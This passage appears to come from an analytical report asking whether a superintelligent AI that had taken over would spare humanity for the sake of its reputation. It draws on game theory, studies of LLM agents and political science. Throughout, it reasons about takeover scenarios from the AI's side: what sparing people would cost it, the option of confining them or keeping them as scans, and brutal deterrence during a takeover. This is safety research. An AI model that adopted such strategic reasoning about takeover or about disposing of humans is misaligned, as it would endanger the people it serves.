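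There is some evidence that people can give credit for good conduct in groups other than their own. In an experiment that Milinski describes, students shared a common pool with one group and then decided whether to help members of another. They rewarded people with a good record equally whether or not they had shared a pool with them. In an exploratory analysis of their 2026 experiment, Tateishi and Imada found no credible difference in how much a recipient's reputation affected people's decisions about helping the donor, whether the donor and recipient were insiders or outsiders. But the outsiders in both studies were other people.

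### Reputation among language models

Researchers can use language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, to study non-human observers. These models learned from human writing, so they are a poor substitute for an alien civilisation, but they are closer to the rival AIs in the argument than Oxford students are.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built RepuNet, a system with 20 agents. Some were told to care about the group and others to look after themselves. In the main experiments, all the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. After each meeting, an agent wrote an opinion of its partner, could gossip about the partner to others, and decided whether to stay in contact.

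In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents with RepuNet ended up cooperating 93% of the time, and agents without it 9% of the time. The results were similar when agents decided whether to join an energy-saving scheme (85% and 19%) and whether to keep to an investment deal (98% and 17%). Reputation mattered more than gossip. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell only to 90% without gossip, but to 46% when agents gossiped without forming reputations. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scheme was positive. Agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut off those with bad ones.

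Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, removed the agents that care about the group and instructed every agent to maximise its own long-term reward. The main game was like Nowak and Sigmund's, except that only the recipient saw what the donor did. In one version, the recipient could then post a public comment, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers tested eight models. The table shows the share of decisions in which donors helped when the game had no known end.

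| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

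The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, helped only when it benefited them. They never helped without gossip, and when they knew which round would be the last, they mostly refused even with gossip, as game theory predicts for selfish players. Some chat models kept helping in that situation, even though it left them worse off. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

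These results support part of the reputation argument. Selfish AI agents can build reputations without a central authority, and they will give up something now to protect them. But an observer who knew that an agent helped only when it benefited would learn little from seeing it behave well while others were watching.

Neither study included a party too weak to retaliate. Ren and colleagues' agents were peers who could drop a bad partner. In Zhu and colleagues' main game, every recipient became a donor in the next round, and a recipient who had been refused could denounce the donor to the whole group. Humans under a superintelligence might be unable to drop it or denounce it.

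The agent closest to a helpless member was a "greedy" one that Zhu and colleagues added to test whether the others could resist exploitation. It never helped anyone or gossiped, and the other agents helped it less and less as its refusals became known. But it refused to help, whereas humans would be unable to help a powerful AI. To test the reputation argument, researchers would have to give some agents power over others that could not help them, punish them or complain, and then see whether agents that had watched preferred to deal with the powerful agents that had been kind.

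## What would sparing humans cost, and what would so cheap an act prove?

The generous students in Oxford gave up £2.50 of the £7 they could have kept, which is more than a third. A superintelligence could spare humanity by giving up a far smaller share of what it owned. This helps the reputation argument, because even a slim chance of a reward could outweigh so small a sacrifice. But it also weakens the argument, because other agents may learn little about an AI from a sacrifice that small.

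### The price of leaving people alive

Greenblatt's estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* are for an AI that has already taken over and is expanding its industry as fast as it can, first on Earth and then through space. People need very little of its energy or matter, so sparing them would mainly delay the AI. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that sets out later gets fewer of them. How long it has to wait depends on how well it treats people.

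| Treatment | What the AI has to do | Share of long-run resources lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stored brain scans | Scan people before its industry kills them | Barely less than for running the scans |
| Running scans as digital people ("uploads") | The same, and supply a little computing power | About a trillionth, possibly less |
| Living people in shelters | Build shelters and move people in, probably in under a month and very likely in under a year | Well under a billionth |
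| A preserved Earth | Do more of the early building in space, which probably takes less than an extra year | Probably under a billionth |

These are rough guesses, and Greenblatt's estimates of the gap between uploads and living people have ranged from nothing to a factor of a thousand. He thinks that once the AI has spread through space, it would lose less by giving humans a whole star than it lost to the initial delay.

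A selfish AI would choose whichever treatment used the fewest resources and still satisfied its audience. If aliens would accept an archive of brain scans, an AI that cared only about their opinion would keep just the archive. One reader of Greenblatt's post pointed out that scans also leave more options open, since the AI could rebuild the solar system later if it met someone who wanted that. Many people would regard being kept only as a scan as death. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death unless the person consented or would accept it on reflection.

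Yudkowsky does a similar calculation for sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so leaving a gap that kept Earth lit would mean giving up less than a billionth of the energy the AI could collect. The gap would have to follow Earth around its orbit. If the collectors couldn't move aside, the AI would need to leave a whole ring open, about 0.004% of the surface, or nearly 100,000 times as much. Feeding people directly could take far less energy than lighting Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would cover everyone, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

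Yudkowsky doesn't find these figures reassuring, because a sacrifice being small doesn't give anyone a reason to make it. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault does not send strangers $77 merely because he can afford it. If he did, he would run out of money before meeting three billion such requests.

The reputation argument gives the AI a possible reason to spare humans, and that reason can be weak because sparing them would take so little of the AI's resources. Suppose better treatment by some audience would be worth 1% of everything the AI will ever own. If sparing people takes a billionth of the AI's resources, the product of the three probabilities in the inequality at the start of this report needs to be only one in ten million. If keeping people as uploads takes a trillionth, one in ten billion is enough. Another reader objected that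 even a billionth of the AI's resources is a lot of galaxies. The value of those galaxies could easily outweigh a faint fondness for humans, but the objection matters less for the reputation argument, because the reward grows with the AI's resources too.

But the objection to Turchin's wager applies fully at such small odds, since an equally small chance of an equal penalty for sparing humans would cancel the expected reward.

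### When the price is higher

Greenblatt's figures assume a patient AI. An AI that valued each year 1% less than the one before would lose about 0.08% of everything it cared about by waiting a month, nearly a million times the one-billionth loss in Greenblatt's estimate. It would also care almost nothing about a reward from aliens a million years later. However, Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs are less likely to try to take over and more likely to accept a deal with humans.

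Sparing humans would also mean giving up more if several AIs are racing to expand and cannot agree to slow down, because a short delay could then lose one of them a large part of its final share. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at carrying out tiny, easy priorities unrelated to their other work. He thinks it possible but unlikely that an AI would likewise have a slight reason to keep humans alive and never act on it.

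The largest drawback of sparing humans may be the danger they would pose. Soares notes that they might build a second superintelligence, and *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) acknowledges that they might side with a rival civilisation. If leaving people free carried a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything, the AI's expected loss would be a millionth of its resources, at least a thousand times what shelters would require. It could reduce the risk without killing anyone, by confining people or keeping them only as scans. This gives it a reason to choose the treatments near the top of the table, which people would like least.

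The danger is greatest during the takeover, before the AI is secure. One reader argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would benefit from releasing a deadly virus, because that would simplify the rest of its plan. Greenblatt replied that an AI can often gain control slowly, and that mass killing early on would invite a stronger response. He guesses that if industrial expansion has not wiped humanity out, the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average and carry a 5% chance of extinction. A very small incentive to keep people alive would lower those numbers only slightly.

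### Separating and pooling

The economic theory of signals goes back to Michael Spence, who asked in 1973 why employers pay graduates more even when their courses taught them nothing useful. He answered that studying is harder for less able workers. Suppose a degree raises lifetime pay by £100,000, and the effort of getting it feels like losing £60,000 to an able worker and £140,000 to a less able one. Only able workers will get degrees, so an employer can identify them. Economists call such a degree a separating signal, because the two types of worker act differently.

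If the degree were a hundred times easier, it would cost the able worker £600 and the less able worker £1,400. The less able worker would still find it more than twice as hard, but both would get one as long as employers paid graduates much more. The two types would then pool, or act alike, and employers could no longer use the degree to tell them apart. A signal separates the types only if untrustworthy or less able senders would lose more by copying it than they would gain.

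Sparing humans seems like weak evidence that an AI is trustworthy. If sparing them takes a billionth of an AI's resources, and the good opinion of others is worth even a millionth, then an AI that plans to betray its partners will spare humans too.

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a related idea in 1975 to explain ornaments such as the peacock's train. He thought they evolved as handicaps, which prove a male's quality because they make it harder for him to survive. John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game seemed to support him. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* describes this model, in which a child can signal how much it needs help, and complete honesty is stable only if the child has to sacrifice a fair amount to signal. If Zahavi were right that honest signals require sacrifice, sparing humans could never be good evidence, because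 it requires so little.

But many biologists now doubt that waste keeps signals honest. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call Zahavi's idea erroneous and trace how it became the leading explanation anyway. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, give a mathematical reason to reject it. In their model, a signaller asks for an amount z of something, such as food from a parent. The parent is willing to give ẑ to a chick in that condition. In the simpler version, where costs and benefits add up, the signaller's payoff close to the honest request comes to

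B(ẑ) + D − ε(z − ẑ)²

B(ẑ) is the benefit of receiving ẑ, D is the effect of the honest signal itself on the signaller's payoff, and ε is a positive number that measures how quickly a false request backfires. Asking for more or less than ẑ makes the last term larger, so the signaller does best by being honest. D can be a loss, zero or a gain, and because it is the same for every request, it doesn't affect the choice.

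Számadó and colleagues point out that this account fits the evidence from animals better. Chicks' begging calls cost less than biologists had often assumed, and peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones. In a laboratory experiment with people, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022, *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*) found that differences in trade-offs affected honesty much more than the cost of the signal did.

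So sparing humans can be good evidence even if it takes little sacrifice, as long as some kinds of AI that others would want to avoid would lose by doing it. A very impatient AI would lose, for the reason given above, and it would be a risky partner because it would break a long agreement for a quick gain. An AI that wanted to hurt people would also lose. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* suggests that living humans would demonstrate restraint, long-term planning and tolerance of weaker agents. That is plausible if the aim is to rule out these two kinds of AI. It is much less plausible for ruling out a patient and treacherous AI, which would spare humans while it waited for a better opportunity. A powerful audience would presumably fear that kind of partner most.

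### What killing would reveal

Even if sparing humans proves little, killing them might prove a lot. Suppose an observer meets an AI and thinks it equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Trustworthy AIs spare the species that made them 99% of the time, and untrustworthy ones 90% of the time. (All these figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 AIs of each kind:

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Chance that an AI in this row is trustworthy |
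|---|---|---|---|
| Spared their makers | 990 | 900 | 52% |
| Killed their makers | 10 | 100 | 9% |

Sparing humans raises the observer's trust in an AI by only about two percentage points, from 50% to 52%, while killing them lowers it by 41 points. An AI deciding what to do should compare these two outcomes, which differ by 43 points. So it could have a strong incentive to spare humans even though doing so would add little trust.

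The economists Bénabou and Tirole make a general version of this comparison in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006). They divide the reputational incentive to do good into the honour of taking part and the stigma of staying out. Honour is the stronger incentive when good behaviour is rare and heroic, and stigma is stronger when nearly everyone behaves well. For instance, people get little credit for having no criminal record, but a conviction badly damages their reputation.

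The stigma in the table depends on killing being rare among trustworthy AIs. Suppose instead that trustworthy AIs spare their makers only 50% of the time, and untrustworthy ones 45%. Sparing still raises trust to about 53%, but killing lowers it only to 48%, so the gap is 5 points instead of 43.

Such norms can sustain themselves. In one of Bénabou and Tirole's examples, most people are fairly public-spirited and few are very selfish. The difference in reputation between those who take part and those who don't is twice as large when almost everyone takes part as when almost nobody does. If people care enough about reputation, both extremes can be stable. By the same reasoning, killing one's makers could be unthinkable in one universe and normal in another, and an AI that had never met another civilisation would have to guess which kind it was in.

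Excuses also weaken stigma. Bénabou and Tirole show that people who stay out lose less respect when observers know that some of them had no choice but can't tell which ones. Suppose that 20% of each kind of AI had to kill their makers to survive, and the rest behave as in the table. An AI that killed humans would then have a 43% chance of being trustworthy, up from 9%, and the penalty for killing would fall from 41 percentage points to about 7. Since humans might be dangerous to a new superintelligence, an AI that killed them would have a believable excuse, and an observer who arrived a million years later might have no way to check it.

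All these examples assume that trustworthy AIs kill their makers less often than untrustworthy ones. Soares and Yudkowsky's comparison with hens implies that they might not. If AIs that keep their agreements with each other are just as likely as others to wipe out a weaker species, an observer learns nothing about an AI's honesty from whether it does so.

### Kindness done for reputation

The reputation argument could also undermine itself, because if every AI is kind to humans for the sake of its reputation, observers can't learn anything about any of them from that kindness.

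In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people's actions reveal only the sum of three motives: how much they care about the cause, what material reward they get, and what they gain in reputation. The more that reward or reputation could explain a good deed, the less the deed reveals about how much the person cares. This would explain why people admire anonymous donors most, although usually under 1% of donations are anonymous.

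It may also explain the results of an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson (2005), which tested 238 people's willingness to become blood donors. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed. When the researchers offered about $7, only 30% did, perhaps because the money made it look as if they were donating for profit. When they could give the money to charity, 53% agreed. Men's rates changed much less.

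Publicity has a similar effect when people differ in how much they care about their image. Greater visibility gives everyone more reason to behave well, but observers also attribute more of the good behaviour to concern for image. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, once an act is very visible, making it 1,000 times more visible increases the average reputational incentive only about tenfold. The incentive keeps growing, so this discounting weakens it but doesn't cancel it.

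The same is true of sparing humans. Suppose the untrustworthy AIs in the table read the reputation argument and start sparing their makers 99% of the time, just as trustworthy ones do. An observer would then learn nothing from whether an AI spared or killed its makers. But if killing humans lost an AI no trust, untrustworthy AIs would have no reason to keep making even the small sacrifice of sparing them. Some would stop, and killing would become a bad sign again.

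The process settles where the loss of trust just covers the price. Say that complete trust rather than complete distrust is worth 1,000 times as much to the AI as sparing humans would cost. The gap in trust then has to be only a tenth of a percentage point, and that happens when untrustworthy AIs spare their makers 98.996% of the time instead of 99%. Observers can hardly tell the two kinds apart, but almost all the humans survive. For their sake it is good that the act is cheap, because a very small stigma is enough to keep it going. (The calculation still relies on the trustworthy AIs sparing their makers for reasons of their own.)

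A defender could add that someone choosing a business partner may not mind whether the partner is kind, as long as the partner will behave well to protect its reputation. An AI that spared humans to impress strangers it might never meet would clearly care about its reputation. That should reassure anyone who could expose the AI if it cheated, but not anyone it could destroy in a single surprise attack, because nobody would be left to expose it.

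### Would a larger gift prove more?

*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* concedes that sparing humans may take so few of an AI's resources that observers would learn little from it, and compares this to a philanthropist spending a tiny part of a fortune on a good name. It replies that an AI could treat its makers far more generously, and so give better evidence that it can be trusted.

The gift would have to be enormous. If a billion galaxies are within the AI's reach, a star for humanity is a negligible share of its resources, and giving up even 1% would mean handing over ten million galaxies.

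A large gift would not be enough to show that an AI is trustworthy either, because an untrustworthy AI could give just as much. Suppose trust is worth 1,000 units to any AI. If every AI loses the same amount by giving, all of them will give when that amount is below 1,000 units and none will when it is above. The gift can distinguish trustworthy AIs only if they lose less by giving it or gain more from being trusted.

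One way this could happen is that trustworthy AIs care about humans. Suppose such an AI gets 30% of the gift back in satisfaction at seeing humans do well. Giving 1,200 units then leaves it only 840 units worse off, and the 1,000 it gains from being trusted puts it 160 ahead. An AI that doesn't care about humans would lose 200 by giving the same gift. The gift therefore separates the two kinds of AI, but the reputation argument is about the kind that doesn't care about humans, and that kind would refuse to give it.

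The remaining possibility is that honest AIs gain more from being trusted than cheats do, even if neither cares about humans. Suppose an honest AI would gain 1,000 units from a long partnership, while a cheat would take 300 before its partner found out and left. A gift of 500 units would be worthwhile only for the honest AI. This is the best case for the reply, since it would give even an honest paperclip maximiser a reason to be generous. But between superintelligences, one successful betrayal could be worth more than any amount of trade. If the cheat could use its partner's trust to seize territory worth 5,000 units, it would be willing to give more than the honest AI would, and a lavish gift might be a sign of a cheat.

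Conspicuous generosity can also look calculated. Bénabou and Tirole model people who can turn down a reward to look selfless. In the simplest version, some people care nothing for their image and others care about little else. The first group always takes the reward, so anyone who refuses it must belong to the second. Observers learn nothing about that person's values and assume they are average. Refusing therefore doesn't improve anyone's image, and nobody does it. An AI that gave humans ten million galaxies but showed no other interest in them would also be suspected of acting for its image.

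It is also unclear why the gift should go to humans. An AI that wanted to prove itself to a trading partner could give the partner something, or hand over assets that it would forfeit if it cheated, and the partner would benefit directly. Humans have an advantage only before the AI meets a partner, when there is nobody else to be generous to. But at that stage nobody has told the AI how much generosity would be enough, so it could keep the resources and give them later to a partner who could say what it wanted. Killing humans is different because, as Turchin points out, the AI could never undo it. So before it meets a partner, the AI has some reason to keep humans alive but little reason to make them rich.

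## When does a strong agent gain more from a reputation for harshness?

Some audiences might mistake kindness for weakness. The Greek historian Thucydides describes such a case from the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC, Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral. The Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice, so the two sides argued about what would serve Athens best, and much of the argument was about reputation.

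The Melians warned that if Athens ever fell, its cruelty would bring "the heaviest vengeance". They added that every neutral state would see what happened to Melos, expect to be next, and become an enemy. The Athenians replied that they worried more about their own subjects, who believed that a state stayed independent only if Athens was afraid to attack it. They argued that friendship with Melos would look like weakness and encourage revolts.

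The Melians also trusted Sparta to rescue them, because its other friends would lose confidence in it if it abandoned its own colonists. Sparta did not rescue them. After a siege the Melians surrendered, and the Athenians killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery.

The Athenians and the Melians both assumed that others would judge Athens by what it did to Melos. They disagreed about whether Athens was in more danger from neutral states that feared it or from subjects that didn't fear it enough.

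### The chain-store model

Two papers published together worked out when the Athenian argument holds: Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. Their example is a chain store with a branch in each of several towns. In one town after another, a local challenger decides whether to open a rival shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. In Kreps and Wilson's version, the payoffs in each town are:

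| What happens | Challenger gets | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays out | 0 | a |
| Challenger enters, chain gives in | b | 0 |
| Challenger enters, chain fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Here a is more than 1, and b is between 0 and 1. The economist Reinhard Selten pointed out a problem with the seemingly obvious plan of fighting the first few challengers to scare off the rest. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to scare, so it will give in. The second-last challenger knows that the chain can't change what happens in the last town by fighting, so it enters too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

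Selten's reasoning requires everyone to be certain that the chain dislikes fighting. Suppose instead that challengers see a small chance, p, that it enjoys fighting. An ordinary chain can now fight in order to pass for one that does. With n challengers left, the next one stays out if

p > bⁿ

A challenger gains b if the chain gives in and loses 1 − b if the chain fights, so the challenger stays out when the chance of a fight is above b. In the last town, only a chain that enjoys fighting will fight, so the chance of a fight is p, the chance that the chain enjoys fighting. With two towns left, an ordinary chain sometimes bluffs by fighting. It bluffs just often enough that the last challenger, after seeing a fight, puts the chance that the chain enjoys fighting at b and is indifferent between entering and staying out. Bluffing raises the total chance of a fight with two towns left from p to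 p/b, so the challenger there stays out when p is above b². Each extra town multiplies this threshold by b.

If b is 0.5, a single challenger stays out only if p is above 50%. With four challengers left, p only has to be above 6.25%. With ten left, the threshold is 1 in 1,024, so a one-in-a-thousand suspicion keeps challengers away, and with 20 left, a one-in-a-million suspicion is enough. The chain rarely has to fight, because challengers stay out until near the end.

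Milgrom and Roberts found similar numbers in a slightly different model. Suppose every challenger values staying out at least three quarters as much as entering unopposed. If challengers think there is about a one in a thousand chance that the chain always fights, one that does will face at most four challenges, however many towns there are. At one in a billion, it will face at most 14. They also found that a reputation is worth more to a firm that can use it often and soon. An impatient chain may not build one. In Kreps and Wilson's model with a = 2, an ordinary chain gives in to the first challenger if it values each round less than a third as much as the one before.

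The same arithmetic can support a reputation for kindness. Suppose an agent meets a series of possible partners. Each partner gains 1 − b if the agent deals honestly, loses b if it cheats, and gets nothing by staying away. If there is a small chance p that the agent is honest by nature, even an agent that would otherwise cheat has reason to behave honestly until near the end. Partners will deal with it as long as p is above bⁿ, where n is the number of partners still to come. With b at 0.5 and ten partners to come, a one-in-a-thousand chance of honesty is again enough.

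Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any result from such a model by choosing which small doubt to put into it, and noted that game theory doesn't help with that choice. So we can't use the model to settle whether an AI should try to look frightening or trustworthy. That depends on what other agents already suspect about it, even slightly, and on whether it would gain more by keeping them away or by attracting them.

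### Governments and separatists

Governments face a similar choice when a region demands autonomy. If they agree, other regions may ask for the same. In *Building Reputation* (2006), the political scientist Barbara Walter tested whether this risk makes governments refuse, using data on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. She scored each government's response from 0 (no concession) to 3 (independence) and used the number of ethnic groups in the country as a proxy for the number of possible future challengers.

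Walter's main analysis covered 86 movements and used ordered probit, a statistical method for ranked outcomes. The coefficient for each additional ethnic group was −0.10. A government that would otherwise have had a 50% chance of conceding something would have about a 46% chance with one more group in the country and about a 16% chance with ten more. She also found that governments that refused one challenger were less likely to face a second or third.

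In a companion article, *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede* (2006), she argued that ethnic groups decide whether to challenge a government partly based on whether it has made concessions before. Her later book, *Reputation and Civil War*, interprets Indonesia's wars in East Timor and Aceh as warnings to the country's other minorities.

The statistical result has not held up well. In *SDM*, Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018) built a larger dataset of 464 movements and found that Walter's data had missed many peaceful movements and concessions. For example, Walter's data showed no concessions to India's Nagas and Tripuris, although both had been given their own states. In 51 cases found in both datasets, Walter recorded no concession in 59%, while Sambanis and his colleagues recorded none in only 4%, or 16% under a stricter definition.

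When they reran her analysis with their own coding, the coefficient shrank to −0.04, or −0.01 under the stricter definition, and neither figure was statistically significant. In a new sample of 101 movements, it turned positive. The original result also depended heavily on India. In *Why Do States Fight Some Secessionists but Not Others?* (2017), Ahsan Butt argues instead that states fight separatists when a breakaway state would threaten their external security, regardless of what other minorities might conclude.

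The evidence on whether concessions encourage further revolts is also mixed. *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?* (Forsberg 2013) found that ethnic groups were no more likely to take up arms after others nearby had won concessions. Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, think the effect depends on how those concessions were won. They studied 723 ethnic groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013. When a government granted autonomy after an armed conflict, the risk that a group with neither autonomy nor a share in government would start a war rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year. The effect almost disappeared after ten years. Autonomy granted in peacetime had no detectable effect, although that estimate was imprecise.

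In India in the 1950s, Jawaharlal Nehru's government made concessions only to movements that rejected violence, and the demands that followed were largely peaceful. In the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi began negotiating with extremists, and violent movements spread across the north-east. A rebel leader there explained in 1989 that the central government negotiated only with groups that showed their force.

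If an AI leaves humans alone when they pose no threat, that is like a peacetime concession, and it gives other agents little reason to think they would gain by attacking the AI. Giving humans territory to end a war would be riskier. Bormann and Savun raise the possibility that a government which defeats rebels and then makes them a generous offer does itself more harm, by showing that fighting brings rewards whatever the outcome.

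### Toughness in the laboratory

*The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) tested the chain-store model on students at Princeton, because historical cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reputation. Each "defender" faced four or eight challengers in turn. Challengers knew that one defender in three did better by fighting than by giving in. The other, weak defenders earned 300 points if nobody challenged them, 160 if they gave in and 70 if they fought.

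A reputation for toughness helped defenders deter challengers. Challengers who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge, and from about the third challenger onwards, a defender who had never backed down deterred many of them. In a follow-up where each pair met only once, weak defenders fought 8% of the time, so most weak defenders who fought in the longer games were probably doing it for their reputation.

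But the number of future challengers mattered much less than predicted. Under the theory, with eight challengers to come, the first three should all have stayed out, because even a weak defender should have fought them. Instead, most first challengers entered, and most weak defenders gave in to them. Weak defenders facing eight challengers were even less likely to fight the first one than those facing four. Some students took the 160 points every time, while others kept fighting when almost no challengers were left to deter.

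Tingley and Walter warn that students' behaviour doesn't show what state leaders would do. Superintelligences would presumably make fewer mistakes than students or leaders, so the model may describe them better than it describes people.

### Challengers and partners

A reputation for harshness is useful when the audience consists of possible challengers who would see a concession as weakness, because the AI gains if they stay away. If the audience consists of possible partners who are afraid of exploitation, the AI gains if they come forward, and a reputation for kindness is more useful. Most powerful agents could be either. Suppose that sparing humans makes another agent more likely to cooperate, by t, and also more likely to attack, by w. If cooperation is worth G to the AI and an attack would lose it L, sparing humans improves its prospects when

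t × G > w × L

(The resources needed to spare humans are small enough to leave out here.)

As an invented example, say that sparing humans raises the chance that another powerful agent trades with the AI by 2 percentage points (t) and the chance that one attacks it by 1 point (w). If trade would gain the AI 1,000 units (G) and an attack would lose it 5,000 (L), sparing humans has an expected gain of 20 units and an expected loss of 50, so the AI should be harsh. An attack by an equal could easily do more harm than trade does good, so even a slight appearance of weakness could matter more than a larger gain in trust. But if w is only 0.1 points, the expected loss falls to 5 units and the AI should spare humans.

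When the audience is made up of equals, w is probably small. Athens's subjects could believe that it was afraid of Melos, because Athens was a sea power and had failed to bring the island under control. Nobody who understood what a superintelligence could do would think it had spared humans out of fear. Equals would also have better evidence of its strength, such as the territory and industry it controlled.

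Killing humans wouldn't prove much toughness either. In the chain-store model, a price war impresses later challengers because an ordinary chain would rather avoid it. A superintelligence would give up almost nothing by wiping out a defenceless species, and an AI terrified of a real war could do it just as easily. Sambanis and his colleagues point out that fighting a weak challenger is unlikely to deter a strong one, since reputations carry over only between similar situations. The same limit applies to a reputation for kindness, so both t and w could be close to zero.

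Harshness is also worth less against opponents who have reputations of their own to protect. Kreps and Wilson extended their model to a single challenger who might also enjoy fighting. Each side then keeps fighting in the hope that the other will back down first, as in a game of chicken. If their starting reputations are evenly matched, an ordinary chain can expect no overall gain, whereas against challengers with no such reputation it would have earned a, its payoff when unchallenged, in nearly every round. Milgrom and Roberts think this fits the price wars with Maxwell House that broke out when Procter & Gamble brought Folger's coffee to the eastern United States.

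Harshness can also create challengers. The Melians argued that some neutral states would attack Athens because they feared being next. An AI that exterminated a harmless species would give its equals a reason to arm, form alliances or strike first. For agents that react this way, w is negative, and sparing humans makes them less likely to attack as well as more likely to cooperate. The Athenians weren't worried, because they thought the mainland cities felt too safe to prepare against them. Superintelligences that could destroy one another might feel much less safe.

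The Athenian argument is strongest for an AI that rules over many weaker agents. If it controlled thousands of lesser AIs that wanted more freedom, they could treat any independence it gave humans as a precedent. During a takeover, the weaker agents might be humans, and the AI could brutally punish the first groups to resist in order to frighten the others. This would give it a reason to spare enough people for the threat to work on, but only while people could still resist.

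An AI could still deter challengers and reassure partners with a single act that shows both strength and restraint. If it first made itself safe from humans and then left them unharmed, challengers would see no sign of weakness, and partners would see some sign that it doesn't destroy whatever it can. The Athenians recommended something similar at Melos, where they told the islanders that those who succeed best stand up to their equals and are "moderate towards their inferiors". They also offered to let the Melians keep their land if they paid tribute, but the Melians refused because they would have lost their freedom. An AI that wanted to impress both challengers and partners would have a reason to make humans a similar offer, and humans would be in no position to refuse.

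## Do strong states judge one another by how they treat the weak?

Whether Athens gained or lost by destroying Melos depended on what other governments concluded from it. Relations between states are the closest we have to large-scale evidence on how superintelligences might judge one another, because only a few states are very powerful at any time, no higher authority governs them, and weak peoples often can't enforce the promises strong states make to them. But many political scientists doubt that governments judge each other by past conduct at all, let alone by how they treat the weak.

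### Do governments go by each other's records?

Leaders worry about their own records. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) opens with a 1965 US Defense Department memo in which protecting America's reputation made up 70% of the justification for staying in Vietnam.

Sceptics reply that rivals hardly look at such records. Daryl Press (2005) studied how Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American leaders in the Cold War predicted what their opponents would do. He found that they looked at an opponent's power and what it had at stake, and he found no evidence that they relied on whether it had backed down before. Jonathan Mercer (1996) offered a psychological reason. People explain behaviour they don't want, such as an opponent standing firm, by the opponent's character, but they explain behaviour they do want by the circumstances. An opponent that backs down therefore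 gets no lasting reputation for weakness.

If Mercer is right, and powerful AIs reason like people, an AI would get little credit for sparing humans, because observers who welcomed this would attribute it to circumstances. If the AI killed humans, observers who disliked this would hold it against the AI for much longer.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the sceptics looked for the influence of past conduct too late, during the crises themselves. By the time a crisis starts, past conduct has already shaped each side's view of what the other cares about, so leaders spend the crisis discussing newer information. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister had concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight over colonial questions. Someone who studied only the weeks after the invasion would find no mention of those cases.

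Their own statistics draw on 2,332 military incidents between 1816 and 2001. They scored a country as having a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it fought and won. Both scores faded over ten years. The comparisons below allow for military strength, alliances, distance and other differences between countries.

| Country's record | Chance that another state starts a new dispute with it |
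|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding for ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, counting only challengers who had not gained from its yielding | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, counting only new disputes over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| No victory for ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50% higher |

So onlookers do seem to learn from disputes they took no part in, though less than the participants do. The lesson also stays close to its subject. Yielding over something other than territory had a far smaller effect on later territorial challenges, and that effect was not statistically significant. (Some of the pattern could come from hidden weaknesses that make a country both yield and attract challengers.)

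This evidence is about toughness, but an AI that spared humans would want a reputation for being trustworthy. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's War on the Rocks essay cites other researchers' evidence that reputation matters when governments borrow money, and that states can have reputations for honesty. Broken alliances are a closer parallel. In *How International Reputation Matters*, LeVeck and Narang (2017) argue that a past violation helps predict whether a state will be a reliable ally only when the violation distinguishes well enough between types of state. For example, a state that abandons an ally in a hopeless war may have done what any state would do.

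### Separate reputations

Even if states do have reputations, a state's reputation for treating the weak badly might not affect how its equals treat it. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that every established state has several reputations. The United States was behind on its payments to the United Nations but paid its bills at NATO, the Western military alliance. Officials at each organisation knew about both records but planned according to the one at their own organisation. Similarly, the United States and its European allies acted together against Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia while quarrelling over banana sales.

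In Downs and Jones's theory, the burden of keeping an agreement varies, and a state breaks the agreement when the burden exceeds what the relationship is worth to it. A breach should therefore worry another partner only if its own agreement with the state is subject to similar burdens and the state values that agreement no more than the one it broke.

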